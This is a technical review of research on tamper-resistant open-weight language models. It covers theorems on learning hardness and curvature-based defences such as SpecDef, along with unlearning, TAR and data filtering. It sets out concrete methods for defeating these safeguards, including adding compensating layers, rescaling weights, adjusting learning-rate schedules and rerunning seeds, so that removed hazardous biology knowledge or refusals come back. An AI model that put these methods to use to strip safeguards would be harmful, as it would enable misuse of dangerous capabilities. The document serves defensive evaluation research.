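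No proof bases the security of conventional ciphers on the hardness of a simpler problem. People trust AES because decades of attacks have failed. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a better attack on a shortened version of AES. According to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026), the attack covers seven of the ten rounds of AES with a 128-bit key and runs 200 to 800 times faster than the previous attack, but it still needs an impractical number of chosen inputs.

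The same model broke HAWK-256, a small test version of a lattice-based signature scheme, in under four hours on a 96-core server. The attack exploits a symmetry specific to HAWK and does not extend to lattice cryptography in general.

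## Theorems about fine-tuning a released model

Cryptographic hardness proofs concern the function the attacker wants to learn. But a relearning attack starts from the published weights, and some theorists have studied how the starting weights affect what gradient descent can learn.

### Alignment between the starting network and the target

Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2022), in *An initial alignment between neural network and target is needed*, proved that gradient descent fails on certain functions if no neuron in the starting network correlates with them. Let f be the target, with values +1 and −1, and let N_v(x) be the output of neuron v under random starting weights θ. They define the initial alignment as

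INAL = max over v of E_θ[(E_x[f(x)N_v(x)])²].

The alignment of a target function f is the average squared correlation between f and the neuron that matches it best. It is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in n, the number of input bits. The theorem is about a padded version of f, which takes n^(1+ε) uniformly random bits but depends on only n of them. Suppose a fully connected network of polynomial size starts from independent random weights. If the alignment of f is negligible, the network cannot learn the padded function noticeably better than chance in polynomially many steps of noisy gradient descent.

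A random ReLU neuron correlates noticeably with every parity of a few bits. Any function on bits is a weighted sum of parities, and its alignment is the sum of their alignments, each multiplied by the square of its weight. A function f with negligible alignment therefore has almost no weight on small parities. Independent random weights have the same distribution after the input positions are shuffled, so a network that learns f must also learn a randomly shuffled f. If 100 of 1,000 bits matter, a shuffle has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹¹ of moving a given set of ten relevant bits to positions that are all relevant. The shuffled versions are therefore almost uncorrelated with each other, and Abbe and Sandon's cross-predictability bound applies.

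This seems to offer a defence, in which a developer would train the model until no neuron correlates with the hazardous capability, measure the alignment and publish the weights. The alignment concerns one particular function, whereas most bounds for parities concern a random member of a class. Anyone with labelled questions can estimate it by running the network on them, without a formula for f. The alignment would also be high if the developer had only multiplied the final output by zero, because a hidden neuron that still computes f has an alignment of 1.

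But the theorem averages over random starting weights, whereas a released model has one fixed set. The weakest assumption Abbe and colleagues can use in place of independent weights is that shuffling the input positions does not change the distribution of the first-layer weights, and trained weights do not satisfy it. When the weights are fixed, low alignment does not guarantee that f is hard to learn. Suppose one neuron outputs f(x)r(x) and another outputs r(x), where r is a long parity uncorrelated with f. Neither neuron correlates with f, but their product is f, so the attacker only needs to add a unit that multiplies them.

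The bound is also weak at realistic sizes. With 100 relevant bits out of 10,000, an alignment of 10⁻³⁴ shrinks it by a factor of only about 10,000, ignoring constants. It also contains the square root of the number of connections, which is above 30,000 for a network with a billion connections.

The measure did better as a rough predictor. On 100-bit inputs, a parity of three bits had about a twentieth of the alignment of a majority vote, and a network that learned the majority vote well did poorly on the parity after 100 passes through the data. This shows only slower learning within a fixed training budget, since Barak and colleagues trained networks to perfect accuracy on three-bit parities of shorter inputs.

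### An attacker who chooses the starting weights

An attacker can replace the published weights before training, and even a small replacement can greatly change how long training takes. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of starting the same network on the parity of all d input bits. With Gaussian starting weights, noisy gradient descent needs exponential time. If every hidden weight starts at +1 or −1 at random, one exact gradient step on the output weights gives perfect accuracy. On the order of d⁴ neurons suffice with ordinary ReLUs, or d² with ReLUs whose output is capped at 5.

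If the inputs and weights are all +1 or −1, a neuron's weighted sum is d − 2m, where m is the number of positions at which input and weight differ. Flipping one input bit changes m by one and also changes the parity, so the label depends only on whether m is odd or even and can be computed from one whole number instead of d bits. With Gaussian weights, the sum no longer gives m.

Learning still succeeds when Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to about 1/d is added to the ±1 weights, but it fails when the standard deviation is a large constant. The outcome between these levels is an open question.

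Abbe and colleagues base their negative result on gradient alignment, a quantity closer to what a defender of released weights would want to control. It is the squared length of the difference between the average gradient on the true labels and the average gradient on coin-flip labels, averaged over the starting weights. If it is exponentially small, polynomially many steps of noisy gradient descent leave the accuracy exponentially close to one half. The theorem applies to a single fixed function and any input distribution, but only for the correlation loss and networks with a linear output layer.

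The theorem still requires random starting weights. Gaussian weights qualify, and so do other random weights with added Gaussian noise in proportion to their spread. Published weights are fixed numbers with no spread, so the theorem does not cover them. The developer could randomize the weights before release, but enough noise to satisfy the theorem would ruin the model's other abilities. And an attacker who knows that the target is a parity can overwrite the hidden layer with +1s and −1s without any data. A guarantee for a released model therefore has to hold for every set of weights that an attacker can easily reach from the published ones.

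### Slowing training by raising the curvature

In February 2026, Rosati and colleagues asked how much a developer could slow later training of a trained model without changing what the model does. The developer could leave the model in a poor local minimum, but these are rare in deep networks, hard to find, and escapable with noisy training. The developer could also try to increase the distance between the released weights and the attacker's goal, but this is hard because pretrained weights are already close to good solutions for many tasks. The remaining option was to change the curvature of the loss.

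Suppose the loss depends on one weight w as ½Lw², where L is the curvature. A gradient step with learning rate η turns w into (1 − ηL)w. If η is above 2/L, each step increases the size of w and training diverges. In a network, the direction with the highest curvature limits the learning rate for all the others. If that curvature is 10⁶ and the direction the attacker needs has a curvature of 1, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ removes a millionth of the remaining distance per step. Halving the distance takes about 693,000 steps. At very small learning rates, updates are also lost to rounding error, and many language models stop learning below about 10⁻⁶.

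Computing the curvature of a large model takes a lot of compute, but Rosati and colleagues prove a lower bound on it in terms of the weight matrices. Consider a network with one weight per layer and output c·b·a·x. The second derivative with respect to a and c is b·x, so making b a thousand times larger increases this part of the curvature by the same factor. For matrices, the largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input, takes the place of b. The full bound also contains factors for how well the directions of neighbouring matrices line up, and it is useless if these are close to zero.

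Their method, SpecDef, multiplies the largest singular values of a few layers by a factor α. It also inserts a new layer next to each one to shrink the same directions by α, so the model's outputs don't change. Applying SpecDef to ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model takes less than 15 seconds. With α as high as a billion, an 8-billion-parameter model's scores on standard benchmarks changed by at most one percentage point. *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, an earlier workshop paper by Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, presented the idea as a way to block all further training.

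In the main experiment, the attackers fine-tuned a version of Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B that had lost its hazardous biology knowledge through unlearning. Without SpecDef, the model scored above 60% on WMDP-bio after 26 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With α = 10,000, every run at all five learning rates diverged within about 13 steps on average, and final scores were between 19% and 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A run counted as diverged when the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, had doubled. Three optimizers that adapt to curvature also failed to overcome the defence once α was large enough.

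Smaller multipliers could help the attacker. With the optimizer Muon at the highest learning rate tested, relearning took 316 steps on the unprotected model and 140 at α = 1,000, though the runs varied widely. Large singular values also make the gradients larger, which speeds up learning as long as training stays stable.

The theory also does not show that training must be slow. Its step counts come from standard convergence guarantees, which give a number of steps that is enough. For the best method that uses only gradients on a convex loss, that number is √(2LR²/ε) − 1, where R is the distance to the solution and ε is the loss still allowed above the minimum. The number grows with L, but a particular model may need fewer steps, so the guarantees do not certify a minimum recovery time.

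SpecDef also slows harmless training, so Rosati and colleagues suggested that a later method could tie the inflated directions to particular kinds of data. They followed this up in July 2026 with *Distribution-specific curvature control with finite-sample guarantees for open-weight safety*. In their October paper, they said the guarantees in both papers hold under specified assumptions about the attack.

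### The price of undoing the defence

A motivated attacker does not have to accept the published curvature. In the February paper, Rosati and colleagues first prove that, if the data are bounded and the activation functions are well behaved, a developer can raise the curvature without limit only by changing the weight matrices. They then prove that an attacker can reverse such changes. Let n be the number of layers and M the largest singular value of any weight matrix. Adding at most (k − 1)n linear layers is enough to bring the largest singular value down to

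M^(1/k),

while the model's outputs stay the same. The principle is that a large number is a product of several moderate ones: a stretch by a million equals two successive stretches by 1,000, or three by 100.

If training tolerates singular values up to some level s, the attacker needs k = ln M/ln s. The attacker's overhead is linear in k, so it grows only logarithmically with M. In experiments that protected a single layer of the Llama model, one added layer was enough to undo a multiplier of 10⁵, two for 10⁶, and three for 10⁹. Relearning then took between 30 and 130 steps, compared with 80 on the unprotected model.

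Based on these results, each layer in the attacker's chain can apparently carry a factor of about 300. The largest number in the standard 32-bit format is about 3 × 10³⁸, so even a multiplier that large would require only about 15 added layers per protected layer.

The team also protected every layer of SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a model with 360 million parameters whose refusals an attacker could normally remove in ten steps. SpecDef itself increased it to 876 million parameters. Undoing the defence then multiplied the size again:

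| Multiplier α | Size after the attack, relative to the protected model |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 4 times |
| 1 million | about 6 times |
| 10 million | about 10 times |

These numbers rise faster than the logarithm of α, and the overhead is higher than for a single protected layer. Rosati and colleagues attribute the higher overhead to moderate singular values multiplying together across many layers. For the largest multiplier, they report 4.99 billion parameters in total, which is closer to six times 876 million than to ten times.

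The increases in memory and time are small in absolute terms. Memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary graphics card, and the time per training step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. If the attack still takes ten steps, it takes 75 seconds instead of 27.

SpecDef as published is even weaker because it does not hide the compensating layers, and Rosati and colleagues concede that it is not secure. They recommend this kind of defence for what they call the safety regime, where nobody is trying to break it and the aim is to stop users from removing safeguards by accident.

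A publisher could try to hide the reparameterization with a secret key. *Secret Coordinates* (Choi, 2026), an MIT course report, analyses a linear model with a hidden layer of width d, which the publisher rotates at random. With the key, a user can efficiently edit the model by rescaling individual hidden features. If the rescalings average to zero, the best edit of the same kind without the key captures on average only 2/(d + 2) of the intended change, or about 0.05% for a width of 4,096. But the rotation does not make general edits harder. An attacker can train all the weights, or a large enough low-rank update, without the key, and Choi states that the scheme does not protect against these attacks.

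### Slow optimization and hard computation

SpecDef makes an easy function slow to learn in one set of coordinates. The function is no more complex than before, and changing the coordinates makes it quick to learn again. If the function itself is computationally hard to learn, changing the coordinates does not help, because the lower bound does not depend on them.

The attacker's work grows at very different rates under these defenses. With SpecDef, raising the multiplier on one layer from 10⁵ to 10⁹ forced the attacker to add two more layers. With a removed parity (against an attacker limited to statistical queries) or a pseudorandom function (if trying every key is the best attack), each additional bit doubles the attacker's work. A developer who could get such growth would have something close to a security parameter. With SpecDef, the developer must multiply α again for each further increase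 in the attacker's work, and the number format limits how large α can be.

Rosati and colleagues say their negative result covers any method that maximizes convergence time on unsafe objectives, but their theorems cover only defences that raise curvature while preserving the model's outputs. They dismiss the other options by informal argument. Dense parities defeat gradient descent for a different reason, which is that the gradient contains almost no information about the target. Splitting large singular values among additional layers does not supply that information. Their result therefore rules out one way of slowing an attacker but leaves open the proposal to rely on the hardness of learning.

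A more recent defence also relies on small gradients. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) object that earlier curvature-based methods must estimate second derivatives, which takes too much computation at scale. SpecDef avoids that computation by working from the weight matrices. Their method controls curvature and also trains models into plateau regions, where the loss is nearly flat. They report better resistance to harmful fine-tuning and to relearning after unlearning, with most general ability and trainability intact.

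Their evidence is experimental. Rosati and colleagues had earlier doubted that simple flattening would work, because a flatter loss permits larger learning rates. A plateau that a developer builds around one set of weights also gives no guarantee once the attacker moves away from them, whereas a network learning a dense parity from Gaussian starting weights is on a plateau almost wherever it starts.

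### Removing information does not guarantee slow recovery

In their October 2026 paper, Rosati and colleagues prove that removing all hazardous information from a model, by the standard measure of information, does not guarantee that the model will resist tampering. Researchers often say that unlearning fails because it hides knowledge without deleting it, which suggests that complete deletion would protect the model, and the proof contradicts this.

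The mutual information between two random quantities measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero exactly when they are independent. For data filtering, the two quantities are the excluded dataset and the trained weights. For unlearning, they are the correct answer and the model's internal representation of the question. If the mutual information is zero in the unlearning case, no decoder can predict the answer from the representation better than it could be predicted without it.

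The counterexample has one parameter, a. The input X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the correct answer Y equals X, and the model computes aX. The developer releases it with a = 0. The output is then always 0, so it has zero mutual information with Y. On any training example the squared loss is

½(aX − Y)² = ½(a − 1)²,

because X² = 1 and Y = X. At a = 0 the loss is ½ and its derivative is a − 1 = −1. One gradient step with learning rate 1 changes a from 0 to 0 − (−1) = 1, and the loss is zero. The recovery time, counted in training updates, is therefore one for any loss threshold between 0 and ½.

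The same example applies to filtering if the model has a second set of parameters for its useful abilities and only those are trained, on harmless data. The weights are then independent of the excluded dataset, and the one-step recovery does not affect the useful abilities. Any certificate that depends only on mutual information must give the same bound for every model whose weights have zero mutual information with the excluded dataset. This model is one of them, so the bound can't exceed one step.

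The example is easy because the input already contains the answer. Recovering a harder target can be very slow, even when the weights also contain zero information about it. A model trained without any data on a randomly chosen 100-bit parity has zero mutual information with the hidden set, yet by the theorem for removed parities, an attacker who sees only averages needs hundreds of millions of steps. The information in the weights is the same in both cases, but the parity is much harder to learn from the attacker's data.

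Two models with the same outputs can take different amounts of time to fine-tune to the same target. Suppose a model with parameters a and b computes abX. At (a, b) = (0, 1), one step of gradient descent restores the capability. At (0, 0), both derivatives are zero, so gradient descent never moves, though an attacker could change b by hand.

Rosati and colleagues turn this into a general limit. Suppose a certificate b depends on a measurement g(θ) that stays the same under every reparameterization that preserves the model's outputs. The certified bound has to be valid for all the equivalent weights, so

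b(g(θ)) ≤ the smallest recovery time T(θ′, P) among all equivalent weights θ′.

Reparameterizing a model can greatly change the recovery time. If a and b enter the model only through their product, multiplying a by 10 and dividing b by 10 leaves the outputs unchanged. Plain gradient descent then behaves as if the learning rate were 100 times smaller for a and 100 times larger for b. The bound for removed parities does not depend on the parameterization, so this rescaling does not affect it.

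In one experiment, the group attached a small trainable component to Pythia-160M, an open language model, and released 14 versions that differed only in the scale of a fixed internal matrix. All 14 had identical outputs and exactly zero information about the task, sorting news articles by topic. The median recovery time was one step at full scale and 306 steps at a fiftieth of full scale. At the smallest scales, recovery did not happen within 500 steps. An attacker can cancel this difference by raising the learning rate, unless the scale is exactly zero.

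Another experiment removed two news topics from BERT-Tiny while preserving the others. Relearning the removed topics took 280 steps in one run, but only 25 after a reparameterization that left the model's outputs unchanged.

The order of training can also matter, since later training on other material can weaken an example's effect without erasing it. Suppose a one-parameter model starts at 0 and trains on one harmful example with label +1 or −1 and 99 harmless ones with label 0, at a learning rate of 0.1. If the harmful example comes last, the final weight is 0.1 or −0.1. If it comes first, the weight is about 0.000003 or −0.000003. In both cases the weight has the same sign as the label, so it holds the same information about the label. Relearning to a loss of 0.01 takes 18 steps if the harmful example came last and 19 if it came first, so the order has only a tiny effect here. In experiments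 with Pythia-160M, recovery also tended to be faster when the target material came later in training.

The October paper gives conditions under which recovery must be fast, which helps an attacker predict success. A certificate would have to bound the attacker's progress along every allowed training path. Rosati and colleagues do not have such a bound, but they stress that filtering and unlearning may still slow attacks in practice.

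### Rescaling the Deep Ignorance models

The most practical test in the October paper uses two models from *Deep Ignorance*, one filtered and one unfiltered, each with 6.9 billion parameters. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned both on 1,173 WMDP-bio questions for 293 updates and tested them on 100 others. They then rescaled some of the attention weights, which needs no data or training and left each model's outputs unchanged, and repeated the attack. They averaged each result over three runs.

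| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slower | 61.5% | 42.7% |

After rescaling, the filtered model fitted the training questions as well as the unfiltered one. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the other direction made it look more resistant than the filtered one, although it had seen the hazardous material. Its median time to reach 60% on the training questions rose from 125 to 225 updates, compared with 150 for the filtered model before rescaling.

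Rosati and colleagues suggest that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance after accounting for parameterization, but they also limit this conclusion to their own runs and training budget. The narrower conclusion fits the data better. On held-out questions, which better measure whether a capability has been restored, rescaling reduced the gap from 14.7 percentage points to 6.0. With only 100 test questions, each accuracy has a sampling error of about five points, so the remaining gap could be zero or twice as large.

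The comparison also favours the filtered model, because the team rescaled only the filtered model to learn faster. Their theorem implies that a fair comparison would use the fastest version of each model. All the runs used plain gradient descent, for which the effect of rescaling is exact. Other optimizers, such as Adam, respond differently and would need their own analysis.

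## Relearning costs measured in language models

When Rosati and colleagues rescaled a filtered model, it relearned faster although its knowledge had not changed. Every measurement of how much training a model needs to relearn depends on the attack in this way. The true amount is the least training with which any attack succeeds, and nobody can try every attack. If one attack succeeds in 30 steps, relearning takes at most 30 steps, which refutes a claim of hardness. An attack that fails after 10,000 steps does not prove hardness, because a different attack might still succeed in 30.

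### Unlearned models

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. They then tested eleven attacks on the unlearned models. Five changed only the prompt, and six changed the weights or internal activations. The original model answered 70% of WMDP-bio questions correctly. Unlearning reduced this to between 24% and 32%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The strongest tampering attack raised the scores for seven of the eight methods back to between 57% and 71%. Fine-tuning could undo state-of-the-art unlearning methods within 16 steps.

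TAR was the exception, at 36% after the strongest attack. But the TAR model's writing was often not fluent even before any attack. On a test of conversation scored from 0 to 1, it got 0.12 and the original model got 0.78.

Damage of this kind can look like resistance. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), a relearning attack on 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B raised accuracy on the removed topics by 27 percentage points for RMU and 30 for a variant of RMU. Models whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little, but that collapse already counts as a loss for the defender under the rules of the game between defender and attacker.

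Relearning can be even faster when the removed item is a single fact. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes a small controlled test in which a model had memorised a secret and four edits each suppressed it. Training on the secret brought it back in one to three steps. The unedited model took two steps to pass the same threshold, so one of the edits made the secret slightly easier to restore.

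### Training against simulated attackers

TAR tries to prevent fast relearning by including the attacker in the training process. The developer first applies an ordinary unlearning method and then trains for 750 rounds. In each round, the developer fine-tunes copies of the current weights θ on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would, and adjusts θ so that these attacks would have worked less well. The goal is to minimise

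λ₁·E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂·L_retain(θ),

where the average runs over the simulated attacks. L_TR is low when the attacked copy is very uncertain about the next word of a hazardous text. L_retain is low when the model before the attack still handles harmless text much as the original did. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two aims. Tracing exactly how a change in θ affects the outcome of 64 training steps would take too much computation, so the method treats each attack as adding a fixed shift to the weights.

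An early version of TAR trained the model to maximize the attacker's loss. The model learned to make the loss rise sharply for the first few steps, but the attack then recovered. Rewarding uncertainty in the model's predictions instead seemed to stop the simulated attacker throughout the attack.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* tested the TAR model against 26 fine-tuning attacks, which ran for 500 steps by default. The attacks raised the model's average WMDP-bio score from 28.1% to 35.2%, while models protected by four other methods scored between 61% and 66% after the same attacks. TAR also reduced accuracy on unrelated subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%. Its resistance was uneven against attacks that train only a small set of weights, and against some learning rates that the simulated attackers had not used during training.

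An earlier version of the paper had made the stronger claim of resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, based on tests with 28 attacks. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) reran three of those attacks with the official code and released weights, five times each, changing only the random seed. The earlier version had reported that two of the three failed completely and one partly succeeded, with a score of about 45%. In the reruns, the best of the five scores for each attack was above 60%.

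The original numbers were within the range of the reruns, so nobody had misreported anything. But an average over random seeds is the wrong measure of resistance to an attacker, who can repeat failed runs and keep the best result. If one run in five works, the attacker needs only five runs on average. Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, likewise found that the same attack on TAR succeeded from some starting points and failed from others.

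Qi and colleagues also examined why some attacks failed. The first gradients in those attacks were extremely large, and the resulting updates probably wrecked the model before it could learn anything. This resembles the early explosion that TAR's developers had tried to avoid. A modest change to the learning-rate schedule removed the loss spike and made the attack succeed consistently. So TAR had mainly made the start of training unstable, much as SpecDef does by raising the curvature.

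The biology knowledge probably remained in the weights, since fine-tuning on biology text that TAR was not meant to affect also restored most of the WMDP-bio score. The protected model had lost abilities it was meant to keep. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, and it often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense.

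### Ten defences and five learning rates

In their February 2026 paper, Rosati and colleagues tested ten earlier defences in the same way. They fine-tuned each model at up to five learning rates, with three runs per rate, and counted the steps until it scored above 60% on WMDP-bio, stopping after 510 steps. The table gives averages for some of the defences. RepNoise pushes the model's internal activations on harmful text towards noise, RR (also called circuit breaking) redirects them, and ELM is another unlearning method.

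| Defence | Score before the attack | Steps at the lowest rate tested | Fewest steps at any rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 93 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 | 20 |
| RMU | 25.9% | over 510 | 23 |
| RR | 25.1% | 300 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | over 510 | 30 |
| TAR | 29.0% | over 510 | 66 |
| Deep Ignorance (filtered data) | 40.8% | over 510 | 126 |

The other four, all unlearning methods, lasted 30 to 50 steps at the learning rate where each was weakest. Most of these defences, like TAR, look effective only at the lowest rate. Even the figures in the last column are only upper bounds, which a different optimizer or dataset could lower.

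The row without a defence serves as a control. Nothing had been removed from that model, yet it still improved from 48% to 60% in 10 steps, so not all of the improvement in the other rows is relearning. Some of it may come from practice with this type of question.

Filtering also ranks above every method that alters a finished model, but its lead over TAR is only about a factor of two. A defence based on computational hardness would need a lead of many orders of magnitude.

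### Filtered training data

O'Brien and colleagues report a much higher number for the Deep Ignorance models, which they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their strongest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious ones, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models still resisted relearning after fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology papers over roughly 10,000 steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles did not change the filtered models' biology scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking.

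This attack was longer than any in the earlier studies they reviewed, but it still took only about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors and used 0.06% as many tokens as the original training run. Combining fine-tuning with a prompt that included a passage containing the answer defeated all their defences.

A filtered model withstood 10,000 steps in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment but gave way after 126 in Rosati and colleagues'. O'Brien and colleagues used a lower learning rate than the one at which Rosati and colleagues succeeded, and they scored the models on stricter versions of WMDP-bio. The 60% threshold is also a strange target for these models. O'Brien and colleagues had trained their unfiltered model only until it reached about 50% on the public test, so an attack that gets a filtered model to 60% has done more than restore what the filter removed, and may have taught the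 model new biology or better ways of guessing. The relevant upper bound on the steps needed for relearning is now 126 for the ordinary test score, but the 10,000-step attack still counts as a failure on the stricter tests.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) studied how the protection from data filtering changes with model size. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and removed medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their strongest method replaced individual medical tokens with a placeholder. At the largest size, the model filtered this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they deleted whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30.

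Relearning was far easier than the factor of 7,000 might suggest. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it matched an unfiltered model of the same size, using whichever learning rate achieved this fastest. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained without medical tokens needed 13 times as many tokens as one that had unlearned them with RMU, while the model trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many as the RMU model. As models grew, the attack took a smaller share of pretraining compute for both filtering and RMU, though the share fell faster for RMU.

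How well filtering works may also depend on the topic. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that filtering out an entire scientific field can give durable protection, while filtering out niche topics or general tendencies such as toxicity does not. They also cite a test on gpt-oss in which filtering was ineffective.

### Refusals in TamperBench

Removing refusals is not relearning in the sense used here, but it is tested in similar ways, and those tests have become more systematic. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. For each model and attack, they searched 40 settings and kept the most harmful result among those in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test. They rated harmfulness from 0 to 1 according to how fully and convincingly the model answered harmful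 requests.

All 21 models scored above 0.74 after their worst attacks, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with defences such as TAR and circuit breaking. Hossain and colleagues also note that papers proposing a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but when other researchers attack the same kind of defence, it withstands several hundred at best.

Without the 10% limit, some models looked very harmful by this measure but had lost much of their general ability. A relearning test needs a similar limit, because an attacker who restores a model's biology score but ruins its reasoning has not gained much.

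### What a WMDP-bio score measures

Most of these results depend on WMDP-bio alone, which tests factual knowledge but not laboratory work, tool use or the ability to plan a long project. A model could score well without being able to help anyone carry out such a project.

The score can also rise without any increase in knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, more than their most strongly filtered model scored before the attack by Rosati and colleagues. They made a stricter version by removing the questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone. In another version, the model is never shown the options together, and the experimenters check which answer it gives the highest probability. The filtered models did no better than guessing on this version.

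O'Brien and colleagues trained models on deliberately false biology texts to reduce their knowledge further, but the models' test scores often rose. They suspect that the biology-like text helped the models exploit hints in the questions.

A score of 60% does not prove that an attacker has a working hazardous capability. A low score can also be misleading, because the model may still have the knowledge. An early TAR model scored about 25% in the standard format, but it scored above 45%, without any fine-tuning, when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in its usual chat format and read its full answers.

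### What hardness would look like in an experiment

A large step count on one model could mean that the problem is hard or that the attack was poorly chosen. Testing a series of models would be more informative. Suppose a defender has some setting n, comparable to the length of a cryptographic key, and releases versions with n = 10, 20, 30 and so on. Let C(n) be the compute used by the most efficient successful attack anyone has found on each version. If each increase of one in n doubles the attacker's compute, then log₂ C(n) plotted against n is a straight line with a slope of one. The defender's own compute must grow much more slowly, because if it also doubled, the defender's advantage would not grow.

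The line would have to stay steep when attackers change their approach. They should be free to choose the optimizer, learning rate and number of weights they train, and to rescale the model beforehand. They should also vary the form of the data, for example by adding worked intermediate steps. If the line goes flat under any of these changes, the defence has slowed one method without making the capability hard to learn.

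Drawing such a line requires successful attacks on the weaker versions. If every attack in a paper fails, the results can't be used to estimate the slope. Cryptographers deal with this by attacking ciphers with fewer rounds or shorter keys, and developers of tamper-resistant models could likewise release deliberately weakened versions. Each point would also need many runs, since the random seed alone could move an attack on TAR from guessing level to above 60%.

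Testers should record the whole attack, not just its final result. *TamperTest* tracks safety and general ability throughout fine-tuning and condenses the resulting curve into one number. But the curve can still mislead if the run stops too early, because progress can come suddenly and late, as it did in the sparse-parity experiments.

As of December 2026, no published experiment on a language model seems to have a setting with the required behaviour. Model size does not have it in Rathi and Radford's data, because the attack takes a smaller share of the pretraining compute as models grow. The attack's total compute may still increase with size, but so does the developer's. A stricter filter can help only until it has removed everything relevant. Rathi and Radford varied how much their filter removed, from 3% to 50% of all tokens, but they compared those models on how well they predicted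 text, not on how fast they relearned. The SpecDef multiplier can go much higher, but an attacker can cancel most of its effect by adding a few layers.

The closest match comes from small networks that learn sparse parities from scratch. The computation needed to train them rises steeply with the number of relevant bits, across many network designs and training settings. However, an attacker with correct labels can use Gaussian elimination instead, and the computation that takes hardly depends on the number of relevant bits.

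## Whether a hazardous capability could be this hard to relearn

All the measurements so far come from models that nobody designed to make relearning computationally hard. A model designed for this might resist relearning better, if the theorems can apply to capabilities that developers want to remove, such as detailed help with pathogens or with breaking into computer networks. There are five good reasons to doubt that they can, though each has a reply.

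### The target is fixed and documented

1. The lower bounds for parities and pseudorandom functions concern a random member of an enormous family, and the attacker does not know which member it is.
2. A hazardous capability consists mostly of fixed facts and procedures, many of them in print.
3. Therefore the bounds do not apply to it.

The best reply is that the random choice can represent the attacker's ignorance. Only one answer is right, but someone who doesn't know it may consider many answers equally likely. If 2^100 nearly uncorrelated functions fit everything an attacker knows, the average-case bound applies to that attacker, even though only one of the functions is correct. (For some gradient methods, as Shoshani and Shamir proved, even a fixed parity is hard.)

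The difficulty therefore depends mainly on how much the attacker already knows. Someone who has narrowed the target down to M candidates, and has labelled examples, can find it by testing at most M of them. A procedure with 20 steps and four plausible options for each has 4^20, or about 10^12, candidates. If published papers give the correct option for 15 of the steps, only 4^5, or 1,024, remain. Reading doesn't narrow down a 100-bit parity or a cipher key in this way, because nothing else depends on the secret bits. But scientific facts are connected to other facts, and scientists publish both. The reply therefore works only for the part of a capability that is both undocumented and hard to guess.

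### Gradient descent has already learned it

1. A developer's model acquired the capability through gradient descent on ordinary data, at a cost K.
2. An attacker can use the same data, architecture and training method.
3. Therefore an attacker can acquire the capability for K, and no valid lower bound exceeds K.

Without a secret, then, an attacker never needs more resources than the developer used. If a defender releases a series of versions with an increasing security setting, the resources an attacker needs cannot grow faster than those needed to train an unprotected model on the same task. The argument also applies to a filtered model if someone has trained an unfiltered version, as O'Brien and colleagues did, but not to a capability that no model has learned yet.

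One reply is that K can be far beyond most attackers' means. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sets a gold standard for removing a capability: restoring it should take about as many resources as creating it in a model that never had it.

The attacker may also lack equally good data. Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, trained two standard transformers to follow chains of lookups. The one trained on 100,000 examples with one, two or four steps learned the four-step task, while the one trained only on four-step examples failed. A developer with a good mixture could therefore teach a model something that an attacker with only the hardest examples could not. But this protects a released model only if the attacker can't find or write easier examples and the model has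 lost what it learned from them.

The argument does not apply to cryptographers because they have a secret key. A developer could similarly train a model on worked steps it keeps private, but most of the hazardous knowledge in language models comes from public text.

### Attackers have explanations

1. The bounds assume that the learner sees inputs and final answers, and no intermediate results.
2. An attacker also has textbooks and worked solutions, and written-out steps make any efficiently computable function learnable, as Wies and colleagues proved.
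3. Therefore the attacker can avoid the hard problem.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, calculate how many examples the steps save. Suppose a task applies T functions in order, each from a known set H. With inputs and final answers alone, a sufficient number of examples for an error of ε, with probability 1 − δ, is

(T ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε.

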